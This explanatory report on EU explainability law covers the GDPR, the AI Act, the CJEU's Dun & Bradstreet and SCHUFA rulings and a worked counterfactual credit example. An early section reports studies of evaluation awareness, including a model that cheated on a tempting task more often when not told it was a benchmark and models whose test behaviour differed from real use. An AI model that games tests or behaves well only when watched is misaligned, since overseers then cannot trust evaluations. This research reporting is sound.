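# Legal Explainability Duties and Safety Interpretability in European AI Law

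## Explaining a decision and inspecting a model

European Union law requires organisations to explain their use of AI in several settings. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, entitles people to information about automated decisions that concern them. *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), known as the AI Act, adds duties for high-risk systems, meaning AI in regulated products or in sensitive uses such as credit scoring and recruitment. It also sets separate duties for companies that develop the most capable general models. Safety researchers try to find out what happens inside those general models to detect dangerous abilities or hidden aims before they do harm.

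People use much the same words for explaining a decision and inspecting a model, and the two came close to each other in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that the European Commission published in July 2025. To judge whether the Code moved European policy towards inspecting the inside of models, one first needs to distinguish the two activities.

### A refused loan and a good test result

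Suppose a bank rejects a loan application after a scoring model gives the applicant a low score, and the applicant asks why. Such cases are part of the official argument for the AI Act. The European Commission's web page *AI Act* states that it is often impossible to find out why an AI system reached a decision, which makes it hard to judge whether someone has been unfairly disadvantaged. The page lists credit scoring among the high-risk uses.

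The applicant needs to know only what counted against her, in words she can follow, so that she can correct a mistake, contest the refusal or apply again with better prospects. A printout of every parameter in the model would be useless to her. How the model treats other customers matters to her only as far as it bears on her own case.

Suppose a company is about to release a language model that did well in its safety tests, but worries that the model did well because it recognised them as tests. Researchers call the ability to tell a test from real use evaluation awareness, and current models have it. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) assembled 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked twelve models to tell them apart. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89 on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect sorting. Within each commercial family,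 the newest model scored highest. The study measured only whether models can tell tests from real use when asked. The researchers deliberately did not study whether models make this distinction unprompted and act on it.

The evidence on that separate matter is recent and mixed. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs. The rate fell to 7% when the prompt opened with a line identifying the task as part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. With the same line, the rate for the earlier Fable 5.1 fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and used one artificial task, and peralice calls the results tentative.

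Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that all six models they studied at OpenAI did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's correct objective or an incorrect one shifted the results substantially, in opposite directions. So the developer cannot correct a suspect test result just by lowering the score, since the score may be too high or too low.

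Reading only what a model writes can mislead a developer about how well it recognises tests. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports the UK AI Security Institute's comparison of two Anthropic models. When asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time, against 12.5% for the older Opus 4.5. Yet it raised the subject unprompted less often, 2.3% of the time against 11.0%. Someone who relied on spontaneous remarks would have concluded that the newer model was less aware of being tested.

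Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for the same mismatch in six openly available models. In each model, a simple measurement of at least one layer of the network distinguished test prompts from ordinary ones better than chance. Yet a second model, used as a judge, found no sign of test awareness in at least 93.9% of the written answers. Across individual prompts, the internal measure and the judge's score were almost unrelated. Limitations in both measures may explain some of this, since the internal measure was guaranteed only to score above 0.7 on the scale just described, and the judge was instructed to choose the lower category when in doubt. Even so, a model's failure to mention testing is poor evidence that it has not detected a test. Heidari and colleagues also mention an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier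 model's alignment because the model referred to being tested too often for the results to be reliable.

The loan applicant asks about a past decision that concerns her, and a good answer is one she can understand and use. The developer asks how the model is disposed to behave across situations that have not arisen yet, including ones that no test can imitate well. Even a perfectly accurate account of why the model gave one polite answer would not settle that. The developer needs evidence that would differ if the model behaved well only when tested, even if a layperson could not follow it.

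Developers have begun to collect such evidence. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), Anthropic's safety documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2 reports that in 43% of audit transcripts, readouts from inside the model connected awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made. The figure for Opus 5.5 was 36%. cheema objects that the document gives little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction, which is what the developer in the example wanted to know.

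### The vocabulary

Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, define an explanation as an answer to a question, asked or implied, that helps someone understand the subject. They choose this definition over several others because it fits legal practice. A legal explanation has to suit its intended audience, which may be "the average customer", but it need not match one person's way of thinking.

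*Responsible AI in Business* (2026) defines two of the main terms in a common way. *Interpretability* means that a human can understand a model from its structure, without any further method. A table that adds points for income and subtracts points for each missed payment is interpretable in this sense. *Explainability* covers the methods that make a model's behaviour or one of its decisions understandable for a particular purpose.

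Researchers who study large neural networks also call their field interpretability, although nobody can understand those networks from their structure. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) applies the word to any work that aims to explain or analyse a model, for instance by uncovering its internal mechanisms. Safety interpretability is the study of a model's internal computation to find or rule out dangerous abilities, aims or behaviour.

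*Transparency* is the broadest term. It can mean any disclosure about a system, including facts unrelated to how the system produces its outputs.

EU texts do not keep to these distinctions. The European Commission's online version of *Article 3* of the AI Act defines 68 terms, including "deep fake" and "floating-point operation", but none of these three. In August 2026, the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) used "transparency rules" to mean that chatbots must disclose that they are machines and that deepfakes must carry labels. The Code of Practice also has a chapter called "Transparency", but it covers documentation for regulators and for companies that build on a model. The meaning of "transparency" in a European document therefore depends on what information goes to whom.

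Most explanations of complex models are *post-hoc*, meaning that a separate method produces them after the model has given its output. Two kinds are common in credit decisions. A feature attribution splits the score into contributions from each input, such as income and missed payments. A counterfactual explanation states which change in the inputs would have changed the result, for example that the bank would have approved the loan if the applicant had earned €200 more a month.

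Because a separate method produces the explanation, the explanation can be wrong about the model. *Faithfulness* is the degree to which an explanation matches what the model computed. Suppose the bank cites a short employment history when the score actually depended on the applicant's postcode. That explanation is clear and plausible but unfaithful. A faithful explanation also does not guarantee a good model. As Sovrano and colleagues point out, an accurate explanation of a discriminatory model will show the discrimination.

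A few technical words concern what one can observe in a neural network, the kind of model behind all current chatbots:

- *Activations* are the numbers that the network computes internally while it processes an input.
- *Gradients* measure how strongly a result, such as the model's error or one of its scores, would respond to a tiny change in an input or a parameter.
- *Logits* are the raw scores that a language model gives to every possible next piece of text, before it converts them into probabilities.
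- The *chain of thought* is the reasoning text that many models write before their answer.

White-box access means access to a model's parameters, activations or gradients as well as its outputs. Most interpretability methods need it, as Orgad and colleagues note, but companies usually keep the internals of their most powerful models private. The chain of thought is text that the model produces, so people can read it without special tools, but it may not faithfully describe the computation behind the answer. It also does not fit easily into the legal duties. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) argues that European lawmakers framed their explanation requirements around systems and decisions, and did not have a readable transcript of a model's reasoning in mind. It predicts that compliance for an AI agent that works through many steps will depend more on reconstructing inputs, actions, approvals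 and outcomes.

### What binds, and whom

The GDPR and the AI Act are both EU regulations, so they apply directly in every member state. Their numbered articles contain the binding rules. The recitals, numbered paragraphs placed before the articles, give the lawmakers' reasons. They guide the interpretation of the articles but create no duties by themselves. As *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) observes, the GDPR mentions explainability explicitly only in a recital, and scholars have long disagreed about how much of an explanation the articles guarantee.

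When the wording is unclear, national courts can ask the Court of Justice of the European Union to interpret it, and they must then follow that interpretation. The Commission also publishes guidance but cannot overrule the Court.

A code of practice has a weaker status because following it is voluntary. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), a company must either follow the Code to meet its duties under the AI Act or show in another suitable way that it complies.

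The AI Act divides its duties by role. A *provider* develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. A *deployer* uses an AI system under its own authority for something other than private purposes. If the bank buys its scoring software from another firm, that firm is the provider and the bank is the deployer. If the bank builds the software itself, it is both. The applicant is an *affected person*, a term the Act uses without defining. Under the GDPR she is also a *data subject*, the person whose data the bank processes.

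The company with the new language model is also a provider, but before release there may be no deployer or affected person. The obvious recipient of its findings is a regulator, which for general-purpose models is the AI Office, part of the Commission.

### Five questions for each case

Laws, court rulings and codes become easier to compare if one puts the same questions to all of them:

1. Who must disclose something?
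2. To whom?
3. About what: one decision, a whole system, or what a model would do in general?
4. At what moment?
5. Must anyone show that the account is faithful?

Sovrano and colleagues sorted the AI Act's explanation duties in a similar way, by audience, thing explained and timing. Not every duty they describe resembles the loan applicant's request. A deployer owes an affected person an explanation of an individual output after the system produces it, whereas the provider of a high-risk system must prepare technical documentation of the whole system beforehand. That documentation is closer in scope and timing to the developer's problem than to the applicant's, although it serves a different purpose.

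Sovrano and colleagues read the Act as requiring a faithful explanation for the affected person. It should name only factors that played a part and omit none that mattered, though it need not cover the model's whole rationale. This is a scholarly interpretation that rests on one legal expert's coding of the provisions. On this reading, the explanation should be faithful, but a duty to demonstrate its faithfulness with a test that somebody else can check would go much further. The applicant can verify that she missed two payments, but she has no way to verify that they lowered her score.

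The instruments are listed below in date order. The later dates come partly from *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, and partly from the European Commission's account of its own powers.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 27 April 2016 | The EU adopts the GDPR |
| 25 May 2018 | The GDPR starts to apply |
| 13 June 2024 | The EU adopts the AI Act |
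| 1 August 2024 | The AI Act enters into force |
| 10 July 2025 | The Commission publishes the Code of Practice |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models start to apply |
| 27 July 2026 | The Digital Omnibus on AI, adopted on 8 July, enters into force |
| 2 August 2026 | The AI Office can start to enforce the duties for general-purpose models |

The AI Act's main requirements for high-risk systems apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses the Act lists, including credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

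## The GDPR: a refused phone contract and the right to an explanation

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract that would have cost her €10 a month, because an automated credit check had rated her as unable to pay. The customer, identified in court papers as CK, wanted to know how Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the credit reference agency that ran the check, had arrived at that result. Her case passed through several Austrian authorities and courts before reaching the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which ruled on 27 February 2025.

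According to the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the agency gave CK a score that showed very good credit standing. It added only that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data about her equally. Yet the profile that the operator relied on to refuse her a contract seems to have rated her unable to pay €10 a month.

CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to tell her more. The agency challenged the order in court, arguing that trade secrecy excused it from telling her more, and lost in October 2019. That decision became final, but the agency disclosed nothing further. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the decision, found that the agency had already done enough. CK then sued to have the decision enforced, and the Administrative Court in Vienna had to decide what the agency must disclose. In February 2022 it referred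 the matter to the CJEU.

### Which words bind

The GDPR places most of its duties on the *controller*, the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. Its rules on automated decisions appear in several articles and a recital.

| Provision | When it applies | What the person gets |
|---|---|---|
| Article 13(2)(f) | The controller collects data from the person herself | Notice of automated decision-making, "meaningful information about the logic involved", and its significance and likely consequences |
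| Article 14(2)(g) | The controller obtains the data elsewhere | The same |
| Article 15(1)(h) | The person asks | The same |
| Article 22(1) | A decision rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects | A right not to be subject to it, with exceptions |
| Article 22(3) | The controller relies on the exception for contracts or for consent | At least human intervention, a chance to put her view, and a chance to contest the decision |
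| Recital 71 | As for Article 22 | The safeguards just listed, plus an explanation of the decision |

Article 22(3) of the GDPR lists the safeguards that a controller must offer, and an explanation is not among them. Recital 71 gives nearly the same list with an explanation added, but recitals are not binding. Most of the dispute over whether the GDPR grants a right to an explanation arose because the word "explanation" appears only in the recital.

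Article 22 allows a fully automated decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or she has explicitly consented. A law that authorises such decisions must contain its own safeguards.

The information duties in Articles 13 to 15 cover automated decision-making of the kind that Article 22 describes. They require meaningful information "at least in those cases", which leaves open whether other uses of profiling carry the same duty. The GDPR defines profiling as any automated use of personal data to evaluate someone, for instance to predict her economic situation, health or behaviour. Article 12(1) requires the information provided under Articles 13 to 15 to be concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible, in clear and plain language.

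### The dispute over whether the right existed

Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman started the academic debate in 2016, two years before the GDPR applied. They predicted that the law would in effect create a "right to explanation", which would let people ask why an algorithm made a particular decision about them. They also expected this right to be difficult for machine learning developers to satisfy, because many of the best-performing models are hard to explain.

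Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi replied that no such right existed. They distinguished an explanation of how a system works in general from an explanation of one decision, and information given before a decision from information given afterwards. In their view, nothing binding in the GDPR entitled a refused applicant to the reasons for her refusal.

They argued that Recital 71 mentions an explanation but is not binding. The European Parliament had wanted the explanation in the article itself, but the final text left it only in the recital. Articles 13 and 14 require notice around the time the controller obtains the data, when there is usually no decision to explain, so the notice can only describe the system in general. They gave Article 15 the same meaning because it uses the same words, including the forward-looking phrase "envisaged consequences". This left only a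 right to be informed about the general workings of the system.

Selbst and Powles, in *Meaningful information and the right to explanation*, took the other side. They thought the debate had focused on a missing word at the expense of the actual text. Information about a system's logic has to be meaningful to the data subject, who will rarely be an engineer. They proposed interpreting "meaningful information" by its function, so that it must at least enable her to use her other rights, such as the right to contest the decision. Whether this is called a right to explanation matters less.

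The timing argument is strong for Articles 13 and 14 but much weaker for Article 15, because a person can make an access request at any time, including the day after a refusal. The distinction between a system's general workings and a particular decision is also hard to maintain when the system is a fixed formula, because anyone who knows the formula and her own data can calculate her own result. The argument from drafting history is harder to answer, since lawmakers who move a right from an article to a recital presumably intend the move to matter. For years the CJEU did not settle the question, so companies could choose the reading that suited them.

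### A score can be a decision

Credit agencies could also argue that they fell outside Article 22, which concerns decisions, because they only supplied a number and the lender or phone company made the decision.

The CJEU dealt with this argument in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit agency. *CJEU, judgment of 7 December 2023, C-634/21, SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)*, a summary on a lawyer's website, describes a consumer who could not get credit because of his SCHUFA score. He asked SCHUFA for information about the logic behind the score and asked it to delete data. SCHUFA gave him the score and an outline of its method, but treated the weights as a trade secret.

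In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when entering into, carrying out or ending a contract with the person scored. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always leads banks to refuse a consumer loan.

The CJEU counted the credit score itself as a decision because otherwise applicants would be left without an explanation. If only the lender's refusal counted, SCHUFA would have made no automated decision and would not have to explain its logic to the applicant. The lender might owe him an explanation but could not give one, because it usually does not know how the agency calculates its scores. Counting the score as the decision puts the duty to explain on the company that has the knowledge. The court also read Article 22(1) as a prohibition in principle,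 which protects people even if they never invoke it.

The ruling widened the GDPR's reach, but how far is uncertain because "draws strongly" has no numerical threshold. A bank that rejects everyone below a cut-off score clearly draws strongly on it. A loan officer who reads the whole file, looks at the score and sometimes overrides it may not, and the applicant would then fall outside Article 22. Article 86 of the AI Act differs in requiring the deployer to explain the AI system's role in the decision, according to Tech Policy Press' *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decisionmaking*.

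CK's case had been on hold since December 2022, pending the SCHUFA ruling. After that ruling, the CJEU asked the Vienna court whether it still needed an answer. The Vienna court did, because SCHUFA had settled who owes an explanation but not what it must contain.

### What the agency had to explain

The Vienna court had asked an expert what CK would need. The expert's list was long:

- the personal data that the agency had used, such as her date of birth, address and sex;
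- the mathematical formula behind the score;
- the value that the agency had assigned to her for each factor;
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value, for example an age band.

To let CK verify all this, the expert also wanted the agency to list the scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers. The Vienna court thought that anyone checking whether the agency's account was consistent and accurate would need at least this much information.

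The CJEU began with the phrase "meaningful information about the logic involved" and compared the language versions of the GDPR, which are all equally authentic. For "meaningful", the Dutch and Portuguese versions use words that translate as "useful", the Romanian version uses one for "relevant", and the Spanish and Polish versions use words closer to "significant". The English and German words can suggest both that the information is easy to understand and that it has some value. The judges treated these meanings as complementary, so the information has to satisfy all of them. For "logic", the Czech and Polish versions use words that translate as "procedure" and "principles".

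The ruling centred on those two words. A person can require the controller to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" in using her data to reach a specific result, such as a credit profile. The explanation must be concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible.

The judges then reasoned that, for automated decisions, the main purpose of Article 15(1)(h) is to help people use their rights under Article 22(3) to express their view and contest the decision. A person can hardly do either without understanding the reasons for the decision. Selbst and Powles had argued something very close to this. The judges also used recital 71 to interpret the article, and concluded that it gives "a genuine right to an explanation", both of how the decision-making mechanism works and of its result. That settled the old dispute against Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi, at least for anyone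 who makes an access request after an automated decision.

The CJEU was less receptive to the expert's list. It held that merely handing over a complex formula would not satisfy the GDPR, and neither would a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise or intelligible enough. The controller should find simple ways to convey the rationale or the criteria. It need not disclose the full algorithm, but it cannot use complexity as an excuse for explaining nothing. The ruling does not prevent a company from sending a formula along with a proper explanation.

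The CJEU described the required result in two slightly different ways. In the English text of the judgment, the person must be able to understand which of her data the controller used. The CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the press release on the case, adds that she must understand how the controller used them. The press release has no legal force, but its version fits the rest of the judgment better, because a bare list of data would not explain any procedure or principle.

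If the profile behind the refusal differed from the score CK had received, she could therefore ask for that profile as part of her own personal data. The agency would also have to explain in plain terms the difference between the two results.

The judges suggested that, for profiling of this kind, the Vienna court could accept an explanation telling CK to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result. This is a counterfactual explanation, although the judgment does not use the term. The judges did not require this form, and they left the Vienna court to decide whether it would be sufficient in CK's case.

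### A counterfactual, worked through

Wachter and Mittelstadt, with Chris Russell, had promoted counterfactual explanations in 2017, soon after arguing that the GDPR contained no right to an explanation of individual decisions. These explanations appealed because a company could give useful reasons without revealing how its model worked internally. A made-up credit model small enough to check by hand shows how this works.

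Suppose a lender calculates

score = 0.5 × income − 0.8 × late payments + 0.1 × years at address

with income in thousands of euros a month, and grants credit if the score is at least 1.0. An applicant earns €2,000 a month, has one late payment on record and has lived at her address for three years. She scores 0.5, and the lender refuses. To find counterfactuals, the lender changes one entry at a time and runs the formula again.

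| Her data | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| As they are | 1.0 − 0.8 + 0.3 = 0.5 | Refused |
| No late payment | 1.0 − 0 + 0.3 = 1.3 | Granted |
| Income of €3,000 | 1.5 − 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.0 | Granted |
| Eight years at the address | 1.0 − 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.0 | Granted |

The lender could now write to her that it would have granted the credit if she had had no late payment, or if she had earned €3,000 a month. If the late payment was recorded by mistake, she knows that using her GDPR right to have it corrected would reverse the result. If the payment was late for an innocent reason, such as a bank transfer that went astray, she can explain that to a human reviewer. If she expects a better-paid job soon, she knows what income she needs, provided that the lender does not change its formula in the meantime. She could also have worked out these conditions from the formula, but only with some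 algebra, and real scoring models have far more than three inputs.

The letter does not give the weight of each factor. She could infer from the income and address entries that an extra €1,000 a month counts as much as five more years at the address, since each closes the same gap. For the late payment, she learns only that removing it is enough, so it might weigh exactly as much as the extra €1,000 or ten times as much. In the formula, it weighs as much as €1,600 of monthly income.

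More seriously, she cannot tell what kind of rule the lender uses. A cruder lender might use a checklist, granting credit to anyone who has no late payments, or earns at least €3,000, or has spent at least eight years at the same address. That lender could truthfully send her the same letter. Suppose she acts on the letter and applies again with an income of €2,500 and six years at her address, the late payment still on file. Under the formula she scores 1.25 − 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.05 and gets the credit. The lender with the checklist refuses her again, because she meets none of its conditions. The counterfactuals in the letter were correct for a few points around her case, but they did not determine the outcome between those points.

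They also don't show how the formula treats other people. Someone who has just moved to the city, has never paid late and earns €1,800 scores 0.9 and fails. With one year at the address she would score 1.0 and pass. If newcomers to the city are disproportionately migrants, the formula may put migrants at a disadvantage. A regulator would want to look into that, but nothing in the first applicant's letter would prompt anyone to do so. The first applicant also cannot tell from her letter whether late payments predict default, or whether the lender ever checked.

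The lender has some freedom to choose what to mention, because many combinations of changes would have earned her the credit, besides the single changes in the table. A lender that wanted to avoid arguments over its records could stress the eight years at the address, leave out the late payment, and still be telling the truth. The CJEU gave no rule for choosing among counterfactuals. Given the purpose of the right, a court should probably insist on the changes that help the person contest the decision, which here means mentioning the late payment.

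Unlike a prose account of reasons, a counterfactual can be tested by someone with access to the model, who changes the entry and runs the model again to see whether the result flips. This works for a formula with three inputs and for a neural network with billions of parameters, because the test does not require looking at the activations. A feature attribution is harder to test this way once a model is more complicated than a sum. The applicant, however, cannot run the test, because she has only a letter and no access to the model.

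### Trade secrets, and who checks

Dun & Bradstreet's main defence had been trade secrecy. EU law protects information as a trade secret if it is not generally known in the relevant trade, has commercial value because it is secret, and belongs to someone who has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. A scoring formula may well qualify. Austrian law went further and, as a rule, denied people access to their data if that would reveal a business or trade secret.

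The CJEU rejected that rule. Under the GDPR, access should not harm the rights of others, including trade secrets, but under recital 63 this should not lead to a refusal of all information. The interests must be weighed case by case, and the judges held, following their SCHUFA ruling, that a national law cannot fix the outcome in advance. The company cannot do the weighing either. If it believes that an explanation would expose a trade secret or another person's data, it must hand the material to the data protection authority or the court, which decides how much the person may see. The judges took this procedure from an earlier ruling on personal data as evidence in court, under which a judge may look at the material first and then release all, some or none of it.

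For someone in CK's position, this victory may look hollow, because she won the right to a plain account of how the agency had actually scored her but not the means to check it. The Vienna court suspected that the agency had already given her false information, and it warned that the right would be "meaningless and useless" if controllers could do so undetected. It asked whether the information must be extensive enough for her to determine whether it was accurate. The CJEU answered that question together with others, and its answer contains no such requirement. On verification, it said only that she can check whether her personal data are correct under the general right of access, but the agency could hold her correct date of birth and still misdescribe how it used it.

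There is still a good case for the ruling. If the judges had endorsed the expert's list, companies could have met their duty by sending people a formula, a set of intervals and a year's worth of scores that they could not use. The scores would also have raised privacy problems because they concern other people. The ruling gives most applicants what they need in a form they can use. CK can expose even the mismatch in her case without a formula. Once she has the profile behind the refusal, she can compare it with the good score she was sent and demand an explanation of the difference.

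The criticism is right about people who suspect their explanation is untrue but have no such contradiction to point to. The word "actually" in the ruling means the explanation must be faithful, but nobody has to prove to the applicant that it is, so she depends on an authority or a court to check. Article 58 of the GDPR lets data protection authorities obtain all the information they need for their work. An authority could therefore rerun a model to test a counterfactual, or compare the agency's formula with what it told the applicant, but the CJEU did not require it to do either. In the trade secret procedure, the authority or court sees the material to decide how much to release, not to test whether the explanation is true.

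The expert's list was the closest thing in the case to a demand for a model's internal workings, and it was meant to verify one woman's score. The CJEU did not adopt the list. A company can comply with Article 15(1)(h) without anyone examining how its model would treat future applicants.

### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

In November 2025, the Commission proposed changing Article 22, on which these rights rest. The change is part of the Digital Omnibus, a bill to simplify EU rules on data, privacy and cybersecurity, including the GDPR. The separate Digital Omnibus on AI did not change Article 22.

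EDRi (2026), a European network of digital rights groups, describes two changes to Article 22 in the Commission's proposal. Article 22 now prohibits fully automated decisions, with some exceptions, whereas the proposal would permit them under certain conditions. The proposal would also relax the exception for contracts, so that a company could call an automated decision necessary even where a person could have made the same decision. EDRi objects that this would give controllers much more discretion. The Commission stated that the proposal was not meant to weaken protections, according to the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026).

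The change matters for explanations because Article 15(1)(h) takes its scope from Article 22. If companies could automate more contract decisions, more people would be in CK's position, and they would rely more on the right to an explanation for protection. Today a phone company that relies on the contract exception can be challenged on the ground that an employee could have handled the application. The Commission's wording would remove that objection.

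The Council, which represents the member states' governments, and the European Parliament must both agree before anything changes. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (March 2026) found that the Council's first compromise text appeared to have dropped the changes to the structure of Article 22. By June the Council's presidency had gone through five compromise texts and reached a version that amended fourteen articles of the GDPR. Tar (2026) reported in *EU 'Digital Omnibus' talks delayed after latest draft lacks member-state support* that this version was taken off the agenda of a meeting of member states' ambassadors because too few governments supported it.

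Ireland took over the file and secured a common position, which the Council of the EU announced on 21 October in *Digital rulebook* (2026). White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the governments kept the existing definition of personal data, which the Commission had wanted to narrow, and added safeguards for using sensitive data to train AI. White does not mention Article 22.

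Negotiations between the two institutions cannot begin until Parliament has its own position. Its members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments on the GDPR and the related rules on electronic privacy, according to *Ranking*, published by the Austrian privacy campaign group noyb. In December 2026, *Digital Omnibus*, from the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv, reported that Parliament's talks had paused after a split within its largest group, the centre-right European People's Party. The EU's heads of government had called in March for agreement on all pending simplification packages before the end of the year. This package now looks set to miss that deadline, and the existing Article 22 remains in force.

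## The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems: a credit-scoring example

CK could demand an explanation only after an agency had scored her. The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems start earlier, with the provider, the company that builds the scoring model. The provider must inform the bank that deploys the model, and the bank must inform the applicant. Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, includes AI systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness or set their credit score, except those that detect financial fraud.

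Suppose a software firm trains a model on past loan records and sells it to a bank. The model is the toy formula from the previous section, which adds 0.5 for every €1,000 of monthly income, subtracts 0.8 for each late payment, adds 0.1 for each year at the same address, and requires a total of 1.0. It stands in for a larger model. If the firm's staff had written the formula by hand, the Act would not cover it, because recital 12 excludes rules defined only by humans.

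### What the provider must document

Article 11 requires the firm to draw up technical documentation before it sells the system, and to keep it up to date. The documentation is meant for public authorities, who use it to judge whether the system meets the Act's requirements. The items in Annex IV's list of required contents that come closest to an explanation are "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms", the main design choices and the reasons for them, what the system is meant to optimise, and "the relevance of the different parameters". The firm must also describe its training data, report its tests (including those for discriminatory effects), and state how accurate the system is for particular groups.

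The documentation for the toy formula could be short and still be informative to an authority. The counterfactual letter in the previous section did not indicate that the formula might put newcomers to a city at a disadvantage, but the firm's test results should, if the firm tested the right groups.

Annex IV's requirement to describe "the relevance of the different parameters" is harder to apply to a neural network that takes in several hundred facts about each customer. The firm could rank the inputs by their average influence, or it could study how they combine for different kinds of customer, which is far more work. Annex IV does not specify which approach to take, nor does it define "parameter". Engineers use the word for the numbers that a network learns in training, of which there may be millions, while the drafters probably meant inputs such as income or late payments.

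According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the Digital Omnibus on AI now lets companies with fewer than 750 employees and a turnover of at most €150 million use the simplified form of documentation that the Act previously reserved for smaller firms.

Article 43 lets providers of credit-scoring systems assess their own compliance, so nobody outside the firm has to check the technical documentation before the system is sold. An authority can ask for the documentation later. Under Article 74 it can also demand the source code, but only if it needs the code to assess compliance and tests and documents have proved insufficient. This is the closest the high-risk rules come to inspecting a system's internals. The source code may reveal little about a neural network, because it mostly specifies how to run the network, and what the network has learned is in its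 parameters.

### What the bank's staff must be able to do

Article 13 requires the firm to design the system to be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output" and use it appropriately. The firm must also give the deployer, in this case the bank, instructions for use with "concise, complete, correct and clear information", covering the system's purpose, accuracy and known risks. "Where applicable", the instructions must also cover the system's ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output. A firm whose product has no such ability might argue that this last requirement does not apply, but the general requirement of sufficient transparency would still bind it.

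Article 14 also requires the firm to build the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the person overseeing it must be able to understand its capacities and limits, notice anomalies, avoid trusting the output too readily, and disregard or reverse it. That person must also be able to "correctly interpret" the output, taking into account, for example, "the interpretation tools and methods available". Under Article 26, the bank must assign this oversight to someone with the necessary competence, training and authority.

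To interpret a score of 0.5, a loan officer needs to know that the threshold is 1.0 and how often the model is wrong about people like this applicant. For credit decisions, "correctly interpret" should probably also include some account of the reasons for the score. A provider could argue that error rates are enough, since they already show the officer how far to trust the score. But an officer who overrides a score normally does so because she has information that the model lacks, for instance that a late payment was the bank's own mistake. If she cannot see that the late payment lowered the score, she cannot tell that her information matters.

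That argument relies on the purpose of the rule, because the text names no technique and sets no depth of understanding. The same text covers exam marking, border control and medical devices, and a method that suits one of these may be useless for another. Naming a technique would also have been risky, because a lawmaker in 2024 might well have picked LIME, a very widely used explanation method that is among the least stable. But this flexibility leaves the first choice of method to the firm, which has an obvious interest in a cheap one.

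### What the bank owes the applicant

The applicant gets her own right from Article 86, which binds the bank and not the software firm. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, the Commission's online version of the provision, lists the conditions:

- the bank took a decision about her "on the basis of the output" of a high-risk system listed in Annex III;
- the decision has legal effects for her or affects her in a similarly significant way;
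- she considers that it has an adverse impact on her health, safety or fundamental rights.

The last condition depends on the applicant's own view, so the bank cannot refuse to explain its decision just because it disagrees about the impact. An applicant who got the loan has no grounds for requesting an explanation, unless perhaps the terms were bad.

Article 86 excludes one category in Annex III, safety components in critical infrastructure such as road traffic or the supply of water, gas and electricity. It also doesn't cover AI in regulated products, because those systems are high-risk under a different annex. Union or national law can create further exceptions.

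An applicant who meets the conditions can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in reaching the decision and of the decision's main elements. To explain the system's role, the bank would have to tell her that software scored her at 0.5, that the bank normally requires 1.0, and that an officer reviewed the case and could have overridden the score. The main elements would include the late payment, the low income, and anything the officer added, such as doubts about the applicant's job, so the right also covers the human part of the decision.

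Article 86 applies only to the extent that other Union law does not already provide the same right. After *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the GDPR provides much of it. Radtke's *Right to explanation* concludes that the ruling leaves little room for Article 86. It argues that the two rights have almost the same scope, because nearly every AI-based decision about a person involves personal data. Article 86 then mainly adds the explanation of the system's role. That could matter where several AI systems interact and the person wants to bring another claim, for example over a defective product.

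The human decision-maker's role weakens this argument. The GDPR applies to decisions that use personal data, but its right to an explanation of an automated decision also requires that the decision rest solely on automated processing. In the SCHUFA case, the CJEU extended that condition only to scores on which a third party "draws strongly". How much Article 86 adds therefore depends on how the bank uses the score.

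| How the bank uses the score | GDPR right to an explanation | Article 86 |
|---|---|---|
| Software refuses everyone below 1.0 | Applies | Adds only what the GDPR lacks, such as the system's role |
| An officer signs each refusal but almost never departs from the score | Probably applies, by the reasoning in SCHUFA | The same |
| An officer weighs the score against the rest of the file and sometimes overrides it | Probably does not apply | Applies on the wording of the article |
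| An officer refuses for an unrelated reason and ignores the score | Does not apply | Does not apply |

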